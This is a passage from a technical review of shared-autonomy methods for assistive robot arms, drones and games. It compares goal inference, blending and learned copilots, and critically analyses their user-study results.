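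Because of the same assumption, the machine never acts to gather information: if the goal will be known at the next step anyway, an action that would reveal it has no extra value. A machine that acted to gather information would move the hand to where the operator's inputs for different goals differ most. For the two cups, this is midway between them, where one goal requires a push to the left and the other a push to the right.

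Javdani and colleagues accepted this limitation because an operator who steers continuously supplies information without being asked. They also cited evidence that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. The first reason is weaker for someone who uses a switch or a sip-and-puff device, operated by breathing through a tube, because such inputs are sparse.

Two further simplifications made the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. The software calculated the cost-to-go as if the operator were about to hand over full control to the machine, so it did not have to predict future inputs. For an object with several possible grasps (a ball in one illustration had 16), it used the lowest cost-to-go among them.

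### What the arm does between two cups

In the experiments, the cost per unit of time was constant beyond a set distance δ from a target and fell as the hand moved closer than that. Beyond δ, the cost-to-go for a hand moving at a steady speed therefore rises in proportion to distance, so each cup pulls the hand straight towards itself with a strength proportional to the cup's probability.

Suppose the machine moves the hand at 10 cm per second when it is certain of the goal. These are the velocities it adds at the starting position:

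| Odds, right-hand cup to left-hand cup | Forward (cm/s) | To the right (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 80 to 20 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 to 0 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

At equal odds the sideways pulls cancel and the hand moves straight ahead. At 80 to 20 it moves at an angle of 17 degrees to the right, while the direct line to the right-hand cup is at 27 degrees. The forward speed is the same in every row because moving forward helps the hand reach either cup.

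This is consistent with the theorem of Farhadi and colleagues that help should decrease as the goal becomes more uncertain. The theorem concerns how much weight to give the machine's action, and its proof relies on that weight becoming more valuable as the belief concentrates on one goal. That is true of the sideways movement in the table but not of the forward movement, which is equally useful for either cup. In their cursor experiment with 12 people, the learned weight averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

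If the odds stay equal and the operator does nothing, the hand stops midway between the cups, where the pulls cancel. If the odds were 80 to 20 in favour of the right-hand cup, the hand would move from that point towards it at 6 cm per second, which is full speed times the difference between the two probabilities. Javdani and colleagues point out that in this position hindsight optimisation behaves like blending with a weight that rises with confidence.

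The cost function also determines where the hand stops. With squared distance, as in Hauser's system, the pull toward each goal grows with distance, so the hand settles at the probability-weighted average of the goals. At 80 to 20 in favor of the right-hand cup, it stops in empty space 8 cm short of that cup. With the cost function from the experiments, the likelier cup pulls harder until the hand is very close to it, so the hand almost reaches the cup.

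Neither cost function accounts for obstacles. If a vase stood between the cups, the machine would move the hand straight at it. In theory, the method avoids the problem Trautman identified, in which two safe commands average to a collision, because it evaluates the machine's action together with the operator's input. But the software used a linear approximation, and the arm executed the sum of the operator's velocity and the machine's. That sum includes no collision check, so the experiments did not test this advantage over blending.

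### Grasping: faster, but with less control

The first experiment compared hindsight optimisation with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending, which used their distance-based measure of confidence. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. The joysticks set the position of the robot's hand, and the software turned it as needed.

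Participants were faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). The advantage was largest on the trials that took longest with blending, but this is weak evidence that the method helps most with hard grasps. A trial that happened to go badly with blending would show a large difference even if the two methods were equally good.

Participants recognised that they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but felt significantly more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their wish to use blending at an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimisation at 4.1. When they had to choose between the two, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, and with ten participants the true preference could be for either method. One participant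 became faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

The recorded movements help to explain the split. Some participants who liked the method let the machine do most of the moving and gave input only to select an object. One of them never gave any input along one axis, because the machine always moved along that axis towards all three objects. Participants who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the machine's movements.

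A wrong prediction only partly explains this. Javdani and colleagues also calculated what the machine would have done if it had known the goal, and one such participant's inputs opposed that movement too. The machine was heading for the right object in a way the person didn't want. Fixing this would require changing the cost function, perhaps for each user, rather than improving the prediction. This participant still finished sooner than with blending.

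### Feeding: help at the right time

The second experiment used the fork, the plate and the two-axis joystick with three modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed data from 22, because one had not understood the instructions. Another participant missed the blending trials when one of the robot's fingers broke. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Participants first said which bite they wanted, then positioned the fork above it, and the robot speared it. Under full autonomy, the robot chose the bite.

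Hindsight optimisation had a higher success rate than direct teleoperation (p = 0.021) and blending, though the difference from blending was only just significant (p = 0.0498). It was also faster than both, averaging 18.5 seconds, and needed fewer mode changes and less joystick movement. Eight of the 22 participants never changed modes with it. Participants moved the joystick less with blending than with direct teleoperation, but blending was not significantly better in success, time or mode changes.

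The reason was mostly that the blending software helped too late. Its confidence was too low for it to help 69 percent of the time, and on average it gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds. By then participants had usually done the hardest part, switching modes and rotating the fork to point downward. One said, "Most of the hard work was done by me". Hindsight optimisation rotated the fork from the start, because every bite required it.

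The 69 percent is partly a result of the design, because the blending method measured confidence by distance to the nearest target and so had to wait until the fork was close. A measure based on the operator's inputs could have started sooner. On cursor movements, Farhadi and colleagues' predictor picked the right target 74.6 percent of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2 percent after half. But three bites close together on a plate are harder to distinguish, and rotating the fork gives no information about which bite the operator wants. The study is good evidence against waiting for confidence on such a task, but weaker evidence about averaging itself, because the two methods differed in both respects.

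This time participants ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control with it. Hindsight optimisation did not rank significantly above direct teleoperation, which on average ranked above both blending and full autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest, but several participants disliked having no choice of food. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to give up control when this saves them from tedious mode changes, which the grasping task did not require.

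Hindsight optimisation had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy, but the difference was not significant. The camera system sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite, and participants could correct the fork before it went down. But as they did so, the machine kept moving the fork back to the wrong position.

The cost function explains why. Within the distance δ, the pull weakens as the hand approaches the target, which Javdani and colleagues had intended to leave room for final adjustments. The pull therefore acts like a spring, falling to zero at the target and growing as the operator moves away. If the software places the target 1 cm to the left of the real bite, the operator must keep pushing right to hold the fork in the correct place. Updating the belief doesn't help, because the machine already has the right goal but the wrong location for it. Javdani and colleagues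 suggested detecting these corrections and reducing the assistance.

### Operators who respond to the machine

The user model assumes that people steer as if the machine were not helping. Participants who let the arm do most of the work clearly didn't steer that way, though their sparse inputs were still enough to select the right object. An operator who stops pushing may be satisfied with the machine's movement or may be waiting to see what it does, but the model treats the lack of input as no evidence for any goal. Javdani and colleagues proposed replacing the model with a game in which the operator and the machine respond to each other.

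Operators can respond only to what the machine's movement reveals. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a dot towards one of two nearby targets. The software paused halfway and asked them which target the machine had inferred. With ordinary assistance towards the likelier target, participants answered correctly in 54 percent of trials, about the rate expected from guessing. Hindsight optimisation may be even harder to interpret, because a movement that serves several goals does not show which one the machine rates most likely.

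Liu and colleagues' solution is to choose movements that also show the inferred goal. Their method adds a bonus for an action a,

L(a) = log P(a | g\*) − log max P(a | g)

where g\* is the likeliest goal and the maximum is over all the others. The bonus is high if an operator who wanted g\* would be much more likely to make that movement than an operator with any other goal. On the way to the right-hand cup, for example, the hand would first veer further right than the direct line. With this bonus, participants identified the inferred target in at least 96 percent of trials.

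When a real robot arm moved legibly, 15 people gave 27 percent less input, and a reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. So people change their behaviour when they can see what the machine has inferred. The experiments did not test what happens when the machine is confident and wrong. Legible movement would make the error easier to notice, but the operator would also have to overcome a more forceful movement. Some participants in the simulation already found the strongest setting too assertive.

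Other work compensates for a robot that does not seek information itself by having it ask the operator for more input. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a robot that chooses its movement by hindsight optimisation, with squared distance as the cost. An augmented-reality display shows the operator which goals the robot considers likely, and a wristband signals when the robot needs more input.

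Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, used the joystick's modes instead. For each axis, their software simulates a movement in both directions and calculates how the belief would change. It scores the axis by how high the top probability would be, how far apart the probabilities would be, and how quickly they would continue to diverge. It then switches the joystick to the mode whose axes have the highest total score. With the two cups, it would favour a mode that includes sideways movement, since a push forward or upward wouldn't help show which cup the operator wants. The arm doesn't detour to gather information, and the operator still decides how to move.

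In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it was more useful with more limited interfaces and harder tasks. Participants could request a switch, and mostly did so early in a trial, when the goal was least clear.

### When the goal is not on the list

All of these methods start with a list of possible goals. If the operator wants something that isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and one of them can look almost certain only because the others fit the operator's input even worse.

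Suppose the operator of the arm with two cups wants a bottle 40 cm directly to the right, which the software doesn't know about. After the hand has moved 20 cm towards the bottle, the detour would be 15.3 cm for the right-hand cup and 31.8 cm for the left-hand cup. Both cups explain the movement very badly, but at a factor of e⁻¹ per centimetre of detour, the odds in favour of the right-hand cup are more than ten million to one. A machine that relies on this belief will pull the hand firmly forward, away from the bottle.

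Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, proposed to measure how well the best goal explains the input in absolute terms. They put a factor β in front of the cost in the user model. The usual method fixes β in advance, while theirs estimates it for each goal:

β = tk / 2(λ + E)

Here E is the extra cost of the operator's path compared with the best path to that goal, t is the number of time steps, k is the number of directions of control, and λ is a constant. A low β means that the operator would have to be steering very badly if this were the goal. Division by the number of steps matters because even a good operator accumulates small errors over time. The machine's weight is then

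α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

for the likeliest goal. If the 20 cm movement towards the bottle took 10 time steps in two directions, and λ is negligible, β is 0.65 for the right-hand cup. The weight is zero and the operator has full control. A nearly direct path to that cup, with only 1 cm of detour in the same number of steps, gives β = 10 and a weight of 0.9.

These numbers depend on the unit of cost. If distances were measured in metres, the movement towards the bottle would give β = 65, and the machine would have almost complete control. The designer therefore has to scale the costs so that the switch happens at a sensible point.

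If β is low for every goal, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list. This also works for skills such as pouring, which a target position can't describe.

Zurek and colleagues tested the confidence-based method with 11 people who moved a simulated arm by keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as blending and better than no assistance. When the goal was missing, blending pulled the arm towards a known goal near the intended path, and participants had to steer against the pull. They made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the confidence-based method, because it effectively let them steer alone. After five demonstrations of each new task, assistance reduced their effort compared with steering unaided and made the pouring movement more efficient.

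Hindsight optimisation was not in the comparison, but it would have the same problem because it relies on the same normalised belief. The method has its own weakness, which is that a very shaky operator who wants a known goal looks like someone attempting a new task, so the machine would withdraw its help from the person who needs it most.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose goals during the task instead of waiting for demonstrations. They describe the system as a particle filter, a method that tracks a hidden quantity with a changing set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle is a goal such as "open the oven". The system uses the operator's inputs to update the weights by Bayes' rule, as before. They add a second step that replaces the particles as the scene changes. Once the oven is open, for example, putting food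 in it becomes a likely goal. A fixed list of goals is the special case in which this step happens only once.

The software queries the language model for many proposals in parallel and groups those with the same action and object as one goal. It stops when it estimates that a further proposal has at least a 95 percent chance of matching an earlier one. It estimates this chance as 1 − f/n, where n is the number of proposals so far and f is the number of goals proposed exactly once. The initial probability of a goal depends on how often it appears among the proposals.

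Fu and colleagues also return control when no goal fits, but with a cruder test. The machine gives no help if the operator's input points more than 90 degrees away from the action for every goal. In the bottle example, a push to the right is only about 63 degrees away from the direct line to the right-hand cup, so the test would at first miss the problem. The miss does little harm, because the machine's weight is only 0.1 and it starts to help only when one goal has a probability above 80 percent. But because it waits for one likely goal, the machine can't give the early help toward several goals at once that accounted for the improvement in the feeding study.

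Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for direct teleoperation, but participants spent less of the time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. In a scene for which the robot had no prepared skills, participants had to do the first run themselves. The language model then wrote code for each skill using the recorded movements, and by the third run every attempt succeeded.

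### Changed minds and noisy commands

Javdani and colleagues assumed that the goal stays fixed, so every past input counts as much as the latest one. If the operator of the two-cup arm pushes 5 cm to the right and then decides on the left-hand cup, they must push 5 cm back to the left before the two cups are equally likely again. Fu and colleagues limited this effect by capping the probability of any one goal at 95 percent. If the cap is too low, however, a few accidental pushes can switch the machine's prediction to another goal.

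Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, treat this as a general dilemma. A sudden push towards another goal may be a change of mind or noise from the input device. They criticise systems that return control whenever the disagreement passes a threshold, because a large disagreement doesn't prove that the operator meant it. Their alternative applies Bayes' rule to the intended movement itself:

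P(i | u, c) ∝ P(u | i) · P(i | c)

Here i is the movement the operator intends and c is the context, including the path so far and the obstacles. P(u | i) describes how noisy the input device is. P(i | c) predicts what people tend to do in such a situation, and a neural network learns it from recorded demonstrations. P(i | c) can have several peaks, for instance one for each side of an obstacle, and the operator's command selects among them. An unexpected push counts as a real change of direction if the joystick is precise, but has less influence if the device is unreliable.

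Song and colleagues tested the system on navigation tasks with people using a keyboard and with monkeys steering through neural implants, whose signals are much noisier. It estimated intent more accurately than earlier methods and gave the best overall balance of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. The method depends on demonstrations that are typical of its user. If an operator moves unusually, perhaps because of a disability, the system would assign a low prior probability to the movements they intend.

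## Learned copilots that need no list of goals

Hindsight optimisation and its relatives need a list of possible goals, a model of how people steer and a model of how the device moves. Designers often have none of these. A drone pilot may want to land wherever the view is good, which is easy to judge afterwards but hard to specify as a target position. A beginner's mistakes may also be nothing like good steering with a little noise added. Some researchers therefore train a neural network, called a copilot, that takes the operator's input and the device's state and outputs the assisted action. The copilot doesn't have to represent a goal explicitly.

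Much of the early work uses the video game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The flags move from round to round, and only the player can see them, so the copilot has to infer where they are from the player's commands. Beginners crash most of the time, so a copilot has a lot of room to help.

### The closest action that is good enough

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copilot by trial and error with a two-part reward. One part, written in advance, penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. The other part depends on whether the player achieved the goal, and in principle the player can supply it by pressing a button at the end of a round. From these rewards a neural network learns Q(x, u, a), the total future reward to expect from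 action a in state x when the operator's input is u. A high Q is good here, whereas in hindsight optimisation Q was a cost. Because the network takes u as an input, a push to the left can raise the value of moving left without any calculation about goals.

A copilot that always took the highest-value action would often ignore the player, who could then no longer see the effect of each command and would steer worse. This copilot instead discards the poor actions and picks whichever of the rest is closest to u. An action stays in the running if

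Q(x, u, a) − Qmin ≥ (1 − T)(Qmax − Qmin)

where T is the copilot's tolerance of the operator's errors. At T = 0 only the best action remains. At T = 1 every action does, so the operator's command goes through unchanged.

Suppose firing the left thruster and main engine together is worth 10, the main engine alone 8, and the left thruster alone 4. The other actions are worth less, down to 0 for the worst. The player fires only the left thruster. At T = 0.6 the cutoff is 4, so the copilot carries out the command unchanged. At T = 0.3 the cutoff is 7, which rules out the left thruster alone. The copilot then adds the main engine, because the combination is the only remaining action that includes the left thruster.

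Twelve people played the game with T = 0.6, using a copilot that Reddy and colleagues had trained without a player and then tuned to each participant. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often than when playing alone. They also landed more often than the copilot did on its own, but crashed more often too.

In a second test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. They too did much better with the copilot. The researchers set T to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the drone did exactly what the person commanded, and the copilot flew only when the person let go. This is traded control. Participants turned the camera towards the object and then left the flying to the copilot. The drone results therefore provide little evidence about the rule of choosing the closest good-enough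 action.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether a list of goals helps when one is available. With a simulated player who reacted late, a copilot that inferred the landing site by Bayes' rule did better than one that received only the raw commands. Designers should therefore use a list of goals when they have one, but they usually don't, which is why Reddy and colleagues argue for learning without it.

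### The smallest correction

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, removed the feedback about success as well. Their copilot outputs a correction a, and the device carries out u + a. Training makes the corrections as small as possible on average, provided that a general reward J stays above a threshold d:

minimise E‖a‖ subject to J > d

For the lander, J penalises crashes, flying out of bounds and, slightly, fuel use, but includes nothing about where to land. Without the first half of the rule, the copilot could satisfy the second by cancelling every command and hovering. In practice, training minimises E‖a‖ + λ(d − J). The multiplier λ grows as long as J is below the threshold d, which gives avoiding crashes more weight until the copilot manages it.

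Sixteen people landed about 90 percent of the time with this copilot. Without further training, the copilot also helped them significantly when the task changed to flying to a floating target. This is good evidence that a copilot can help with a goal it hasn't been given, at least when most failures are crashes.

A second study, in which another 16 people flew a simulated drone to a target, had less favourable results. The copilot significantly reduced crashes for 11 of them but raised the success rate for only seven. It often kept the drone level instead of following their commands, and they ran out of time, which is a milder form of the hovering problem.

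Training took 100 million time steps, far more than any person could play, so the copilot practised with simulated players. Schaff and Walter found that the choice of simulated player matters greatly. They built some by imitating novices, and these crashed in 99.6 percent of landings when they flew alone. With the help of a copilot that had practised with a late-reacting expert, they still crashed in 98.8 percent. The crash rate fell to 48.1 percent with a copilot that had practised with an expert who sometimes made random moves, and to 1.5 percent with one that had practised with the imitated novices.

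A copilot may not be useful even to the pilot it trained with. In the drone task, the late-reacting simulated pilot reached the target 68 percent of the time alone, but only 6 percent of the time with the copilot it had trained with. Crashes fell from 23 percent to under 1 percent because the drone mostly failed to reach the target.

### Adding noise and taking it away

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a copilot without rewards or simulated players. They used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, the software adds random noise to an expert's action and the network learns to predict that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove the predicted noise step by step until it has an action that an expert might take in the current state. The researchers deleted the goal positions from the expert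 recordings, so the model learned what experts do in general.

To assist someone, the copilot starts from that person's action and adds only part of the noise:

√s · u + √(1 − s) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and s falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The network then removes noise for the same number of steps. With little noise, the result stays close to u, which Yoneda and colleagues call fidelity. With a lot of noise, it looks like something an expert would do, which they call conformity, but it loses most of the information about what the operator wanted.

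This is closer to averaging than it looks. If the experts' actions in some state form a single bell curve with mean m and variance v, a perfect diffusion model produces on average the blend (1 − α)u + αm, with

α = (1 − s)/((1 − s) + sv)

This has the same form as the weight Trautman derived for ordinary blending. With s = 0.8 and v = 0.25, for example, the machine's share is one half. The pull is stronger where experts all do nearly the same thing.

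The two methods give different results when experts act differently from one another. Suppose experts steer fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), equally often, and the operator steers fully right. An ideal diffusion model always outputs one of these two actions, never their useless average of zero. It steers fully right more than 99 percent of the time at s = 0.9, about 87 percent at s = 0.64, and about 55 percent, close to chance, at s = 0.1. So the method avoids Trautman's collision between two safe paths, but with too much noise it may steer fully toward the path the operator rejected. In a simulated steering task with one goal on the left and one on the right, Yoneda and colleagues found that the paths split evenly between the goals at the highest noise levels, although the simulated operator always wanted the left one.

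They then tested the copilot with 17 people, who played ten rounds of each game with help and ten without. In Lunar Lander, success rose from 1.76 to 32.35 percent. The gain is highly significant, but the players' input may have contributed little to it. In the simulations, a pilot that gave no input landed successfully 27 percent of the time with the copilot, and 170 assisted rounds are too few to distinguish 32 from 27 percent. The floating-target game gives better evidence that the copilot used people's commands. Participants' success in that game rose from 17 to 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the pilot that gave no input.

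The researchers also had 14 people use a real robot arm to put a ring on one of two posts. The success rate rose from 89 to 100 percent, and the average attempt went from 209 steps to 144.

Removing noise in many small steps takes time, which is a problem for a device that needs a new command many times a second. *FlashBack* (2025) speeds this up with a consistency model, a network that learns to turn a noisy action into a clean one in a single step.

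### Stepping in only when every goal agrees

A diffusion copilot modifies every command, including good ones, which can make performance much worse. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) simulated an expert who moved a two-jointed arm to targets that could appear anywhere within reach. The expert hit 18.8 targets a minute alone, but none with a diffusion copilot that was always on. They suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position from the expert's movements.

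Their method, IDA, adds a test. The copilot proposes an action a, and the device carries it out only if

Q(x, a, g) > Q(x, u, g) for every goal g

Otherwise the copilot leaves the operator's action unchanged. Q comes from an expert policy trained in simulation with the goals visible. If a player is about to flip the spacecraft over, almost any other action is better wherever the flags are, so the copilot intervenes. If the player is drifting left, that could be right for some goal, so the copilot does not intervene. With this test, the simulated expert's score returned to 18.8 hits a minute, and a pilot that made random errors improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

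Eight people played Lunar Lander under three conditions without being told which one was active:

| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Always-on diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

They found IDA easier to use than the always-on copilot and felt more in control. But the always-on copilot crashed less often, so the better choice depends on how bad a crash is compared with a failure to land. The always-on copilot was Yoneda and colleagues' design, which had a success rate of only 32 percent in their own study, so success rates from different Lunar Lander experiments are evidently not comparable, even for the same method.

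McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does no worse than the operator if the operator is nearly perfect, and no worse than the copilot if the operator is nearly as bad as possible. The theorem doesn't cover operators in between, which includes most people. The method also needs a set of goals again, because the software has to check each one. It still worked when the researchers replaced the goals with stand-ins, such as the positions the arm could reach next. But one absurd goal in the set is enough to block useful help. They suggest dropping unlikely goals, which would require estimating how likely each goal is, as Javdani and colleagues did.

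### Five minutes of practice data

Assembly work requires more precision than games, because a misalignment of a millimetre can jam a part. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a correcting copilot like Schaff and Walter's for fitting a gear onto a shaft, threading a nut and inserting a peg. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a digital twin, a simulation whose controller and physics they had adjusted to match the real robot.

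Their simulated operator stores less than five minutes of real commands. At each step it picks at random from the stored commands that best match the current situation and replays the short sequence that followed, with some noise added to make it stray a little. When the copilot leads it somewhere new, it still falls back on something a person actually did, whereas a neural network trained to imitate people from so little data predicts badly in new situations.

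The researchers compared copilots in simulation by how far each got with the job. These are the scores for threading the nut, where 1 means finished:

| Simulated operator | Alone | With a diffusion copilot | With the correcting copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Expert with random errors | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Replayed human commands | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Network imitating people | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

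The diffusion copilot brought every operator to roughly the same modest score, which helped the worst and more than halved the score of the best. Its training data came from successful runs and its model scored 0.61 alone, so the damage came from combining two competent controllers. The correcting copilot also did some harm, lowering the expert's score on the easier peg task from 0.99 to 0.93.

Sixteen male students then used the real robot. Twelve novices did the gear and peg tasks, and four experienced operators threaded the nut. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30 percent for the nut, and participants reported less workload. Their ratings need some caution, because the instructions told them which mode was active and that the copilot would finish the insertion or regulate the force for them. The study shows that a learned copilot can supply precision, but there was only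 one nut and one bolt, so the goal was never in much doubt and the results don't show that a copilot can work out what someone wants.

Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated operator behaves the same with help as without it, whereas real people adapt. Someone who discovers that the copilot aligns the peg may stop trying to align it, and the copilot was never trained with such an operator. Schaff and Walter raised the same problem six years earlier. Sha and colleagues propose updating the simulated operator as people change, but have not yet tried this.

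One way to limit such conflicts is to have the copilot control something the operator doesn't. In *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the operator commands the position and angle of the robot's hand, while a network uses images from a wrist camera to set how stiffly the arm holds that position in each direction. When the robot opens a cabinet, for instance, the arm is stiff along the door's arc and soft across it, so a slightly wrong movement doesn't wrench the hinge.

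Eighteen people tried this on a vase, a peg and a cabinet door. With the copilot, they succeeded in 87 percent of trials when wiping the vase, compared with 76 percent when the arm was always soft and 24 percent when it was always stiff. With the door, the soft arm had the highest success rate (83 against 70 percent) but took longer. Participants felt significantly more in control with the copilot than with either fixed setting. Studies of assistance that moves the arm usually find the opposite. A plausible reason for the difference is that this copilot left people to choose where the hand should go.

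### Steering a large pretrained model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can attempt many tasks from a spoken or written instruction, so it might replace a separate copilot for each job. Its weakness is reliability in unfamiliar scenes. *SAPS* uses a person's occasional commands to get such a model through its failures, without retraining it. It blends the two commands by one of three rules. The equal blend, with α = 0.5 while the person steers, is the simplest. Under "takeover", α is 0 while the person steers and 1 otherwise. The third rule depends on agreement:

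α = 1/(1 + e^(−6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the person's command and the machine's. If they point the same way, the machine gets nearly all the control. If they are opposed the person does, and at a right angle each gets half.

Fourteen people tried each rule in simulation, and 13 of them also did so on a real arm, using it to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the real arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds per attempt.

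| | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, all three rules were significantly better than the person alone, and people steered for less than half of the time. In simulation, only the agreement rule was significantly better. The equal blend did no better than unassisted steering, probably because one task required a long movement in the direction opposite to the model's, and at α = 0.5 two opposite full-speed commands cancel out. Takeover had the best result on hardware but doesn't really blend the commands, so the study gives little reason to think that blending causes the improvement. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the model act when the person isn't steering.

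The size of the gain also depends on how hard unassisted control is. When an expert operator stood in the same room as the robot, unassisted steering succeeded in every trial on three other tasks, so the model could only add speed. In another benchmark, the model already did well alone, completing all five steps in 19 of 30 sequences. With an expert's help under the agreement rule, it completed 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

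A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia also tested the system at home, steering with his shoulders. In simulation, his success rate was 8.3 percent higher with assistance and his times were 16.9 percent shorter. On the real arm, assistance made him 15.5 percent faster and he was equally successful. Yet he ranked unassisted control first in both settings, and on the real arm he rated the workload of unassisted control at 27.5 out of 100, against 37 to 44 for the assisted modes. The researchers attribute this to his unusual expertise and note that he had no training with the assistance and didn't know which mode was active. Training might change his mind, but his preference matters because he is the only participant from the group the technology is meant to serve.

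In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) observed that VLAs usually head for the right object and then fail at the moment of contact. Their system therefore lets the model reach by itself. When a small network estimates from the wrist camera that contact is near, and the model is also about to open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper and asks the user to take the joystick, using an on-screen message and a vibration. The user can also step in at any other time.

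While the user steers, the system treats the command as a noisy measurement of the intended action, as in Robot Trajectron V2, by some of the same researchers. Here the VLA predicts which actions are likely. It produces an action by gradually transforming noise, and at every step the system shifts the result towards the user's command. The strength of this shift depends on how precise the designer assumes the joystick to be. The final movement can therefore be both likely according to the model and consistent with the command, instead of an average of the two taken at the end.

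Song and colleagues also tried Yoneda's method of starting from a partly noised command, but it worked badly with this model. The VLA generates 32 numbers at each step, of which only eight move the robot. A person's command supplies those eight, and random noise in the other 24 made the arm jerk. Guiding the whole generation process instead reduced jerk by a factor of 6.7.

In the main study, 17 novices had seven minutes to tidy a table, which involved opening a drawer, putting a grape in it and placing three other objects. On average they completed 91.3 percent of the job with Assistron, 96.3 percent with the joystick alone and 13.7 percent when they could only give the VLA spoken instructions. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 against 306 seconds), but people gave input for only 56.5 percent of that time. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort, but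 trusted Assistron less than the joystick.

People who were slower with the joystick saved more time with Assistron, with a correlation of 0.76 between joystick time and time saved. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because time saved is calculated from joystick time, so anyone who happened to have a bad joystick run would appear to save more. Unlike *SAPS*, Assistron didn't help people complete more of the task. It let them get nearly the same result with less work, which matters most to someone who tires quickly. All the participants were able-bodied, so the study can't show how much such a person would benefit.

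Casper, a 2025 system that Song and colleagues cite, uses a pretrained vision-language model to infer what the operator is trying to do, so that the robot can help. The model does not move the arm. This is still goal inference, but the model's general knowledge replaces a fixed list of goals, much as in the work of Fu and colleagues.

### Learning from one user, and from brain signals

Most of these copilots stop learning once people start to use them, but ILSA (Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy) keeps learning. As Wang and colleagues describe this line of work, the copilot starts out weak, helps someone with a task, and uses the resulting data to improve. Over time it does more of the work on its own, though the person remains involved. The initial simulated user can be less accurate because the copilot can correct its assumptions later, but people still have to work with a weak copilot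 in the early sessions.

Brain-computer interfaces need assistance more than most devices because the signals they decode are noisy and carry little information. In 2017 Katharina Muelling and colleagues described shared control of a robot arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. *SAPS* cites their work as evidence that assistance can make a complex arm usable through such a limited interface. According to Reddy and colleagues, much other research on these interfaces uses algorithms that adapt the decoder, the software that turns neural signals into commands. These algorithms typically track the movement the person wants at each moment, whereas Reddy's copilot works towards an outcome many steps away, such as a safe landing.

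### When the operator wants something unusual

A copilot that learns from examples pulls the user's actions towards those in the examples. Yoneda and colleagues state that they assume whatever the user intends has some probability under the demonstrations, and Song and colleagues assume the same about corrections to their VLA. If a user wants to set a cup upside down to dry but every demonstration places cups upright, the model treats the turn of the wrist as an error and reduces it. Even if the user pushes harder, the system cannot distinguish a deliberate movement from a shaky hand.

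Researchers have proposed several remedies. IDA leaves the command alone unless another action is better for every goal, which protects the upside-down cup if the value function covers that goal. The agreement rule in *SAPS* gives the person control when they steer directly against the machine, but the machine keeps half when they steer at a right angle to it. Its researchers admit that a person who wants to pass an obstacle on the right while the model goes left may hit it, which is Trautman's objection. Song and colleagues suggest detecting commands that are improbable under the model and returning to plain joystick control. Zurek and colleagues' confidence measure does the same for missing goals, but it withdrew help from the shakiest operators, and a learned detector would probably do so too.

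A learned copilot's actions are also harder to explain. A system with a belief over three bites of food can display that belief, and an engineer can check whether the prediction or the motion was at fault. A network that maps commands directly to actions has no such belief to display. Some of Reddy and colleagues' participants found their copilot inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, and they could not find out what it was responding to. The tolerance T and the noise level let a designer adjust the overall amount of help, but they don't explain any particular movement. IDA's overrides are easier to explain because an engineer can check that the copilot's action scored higher for every goal, though the scores still come from a neural network.

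## Leaving the driver in command: safety filters and forces on the wheel

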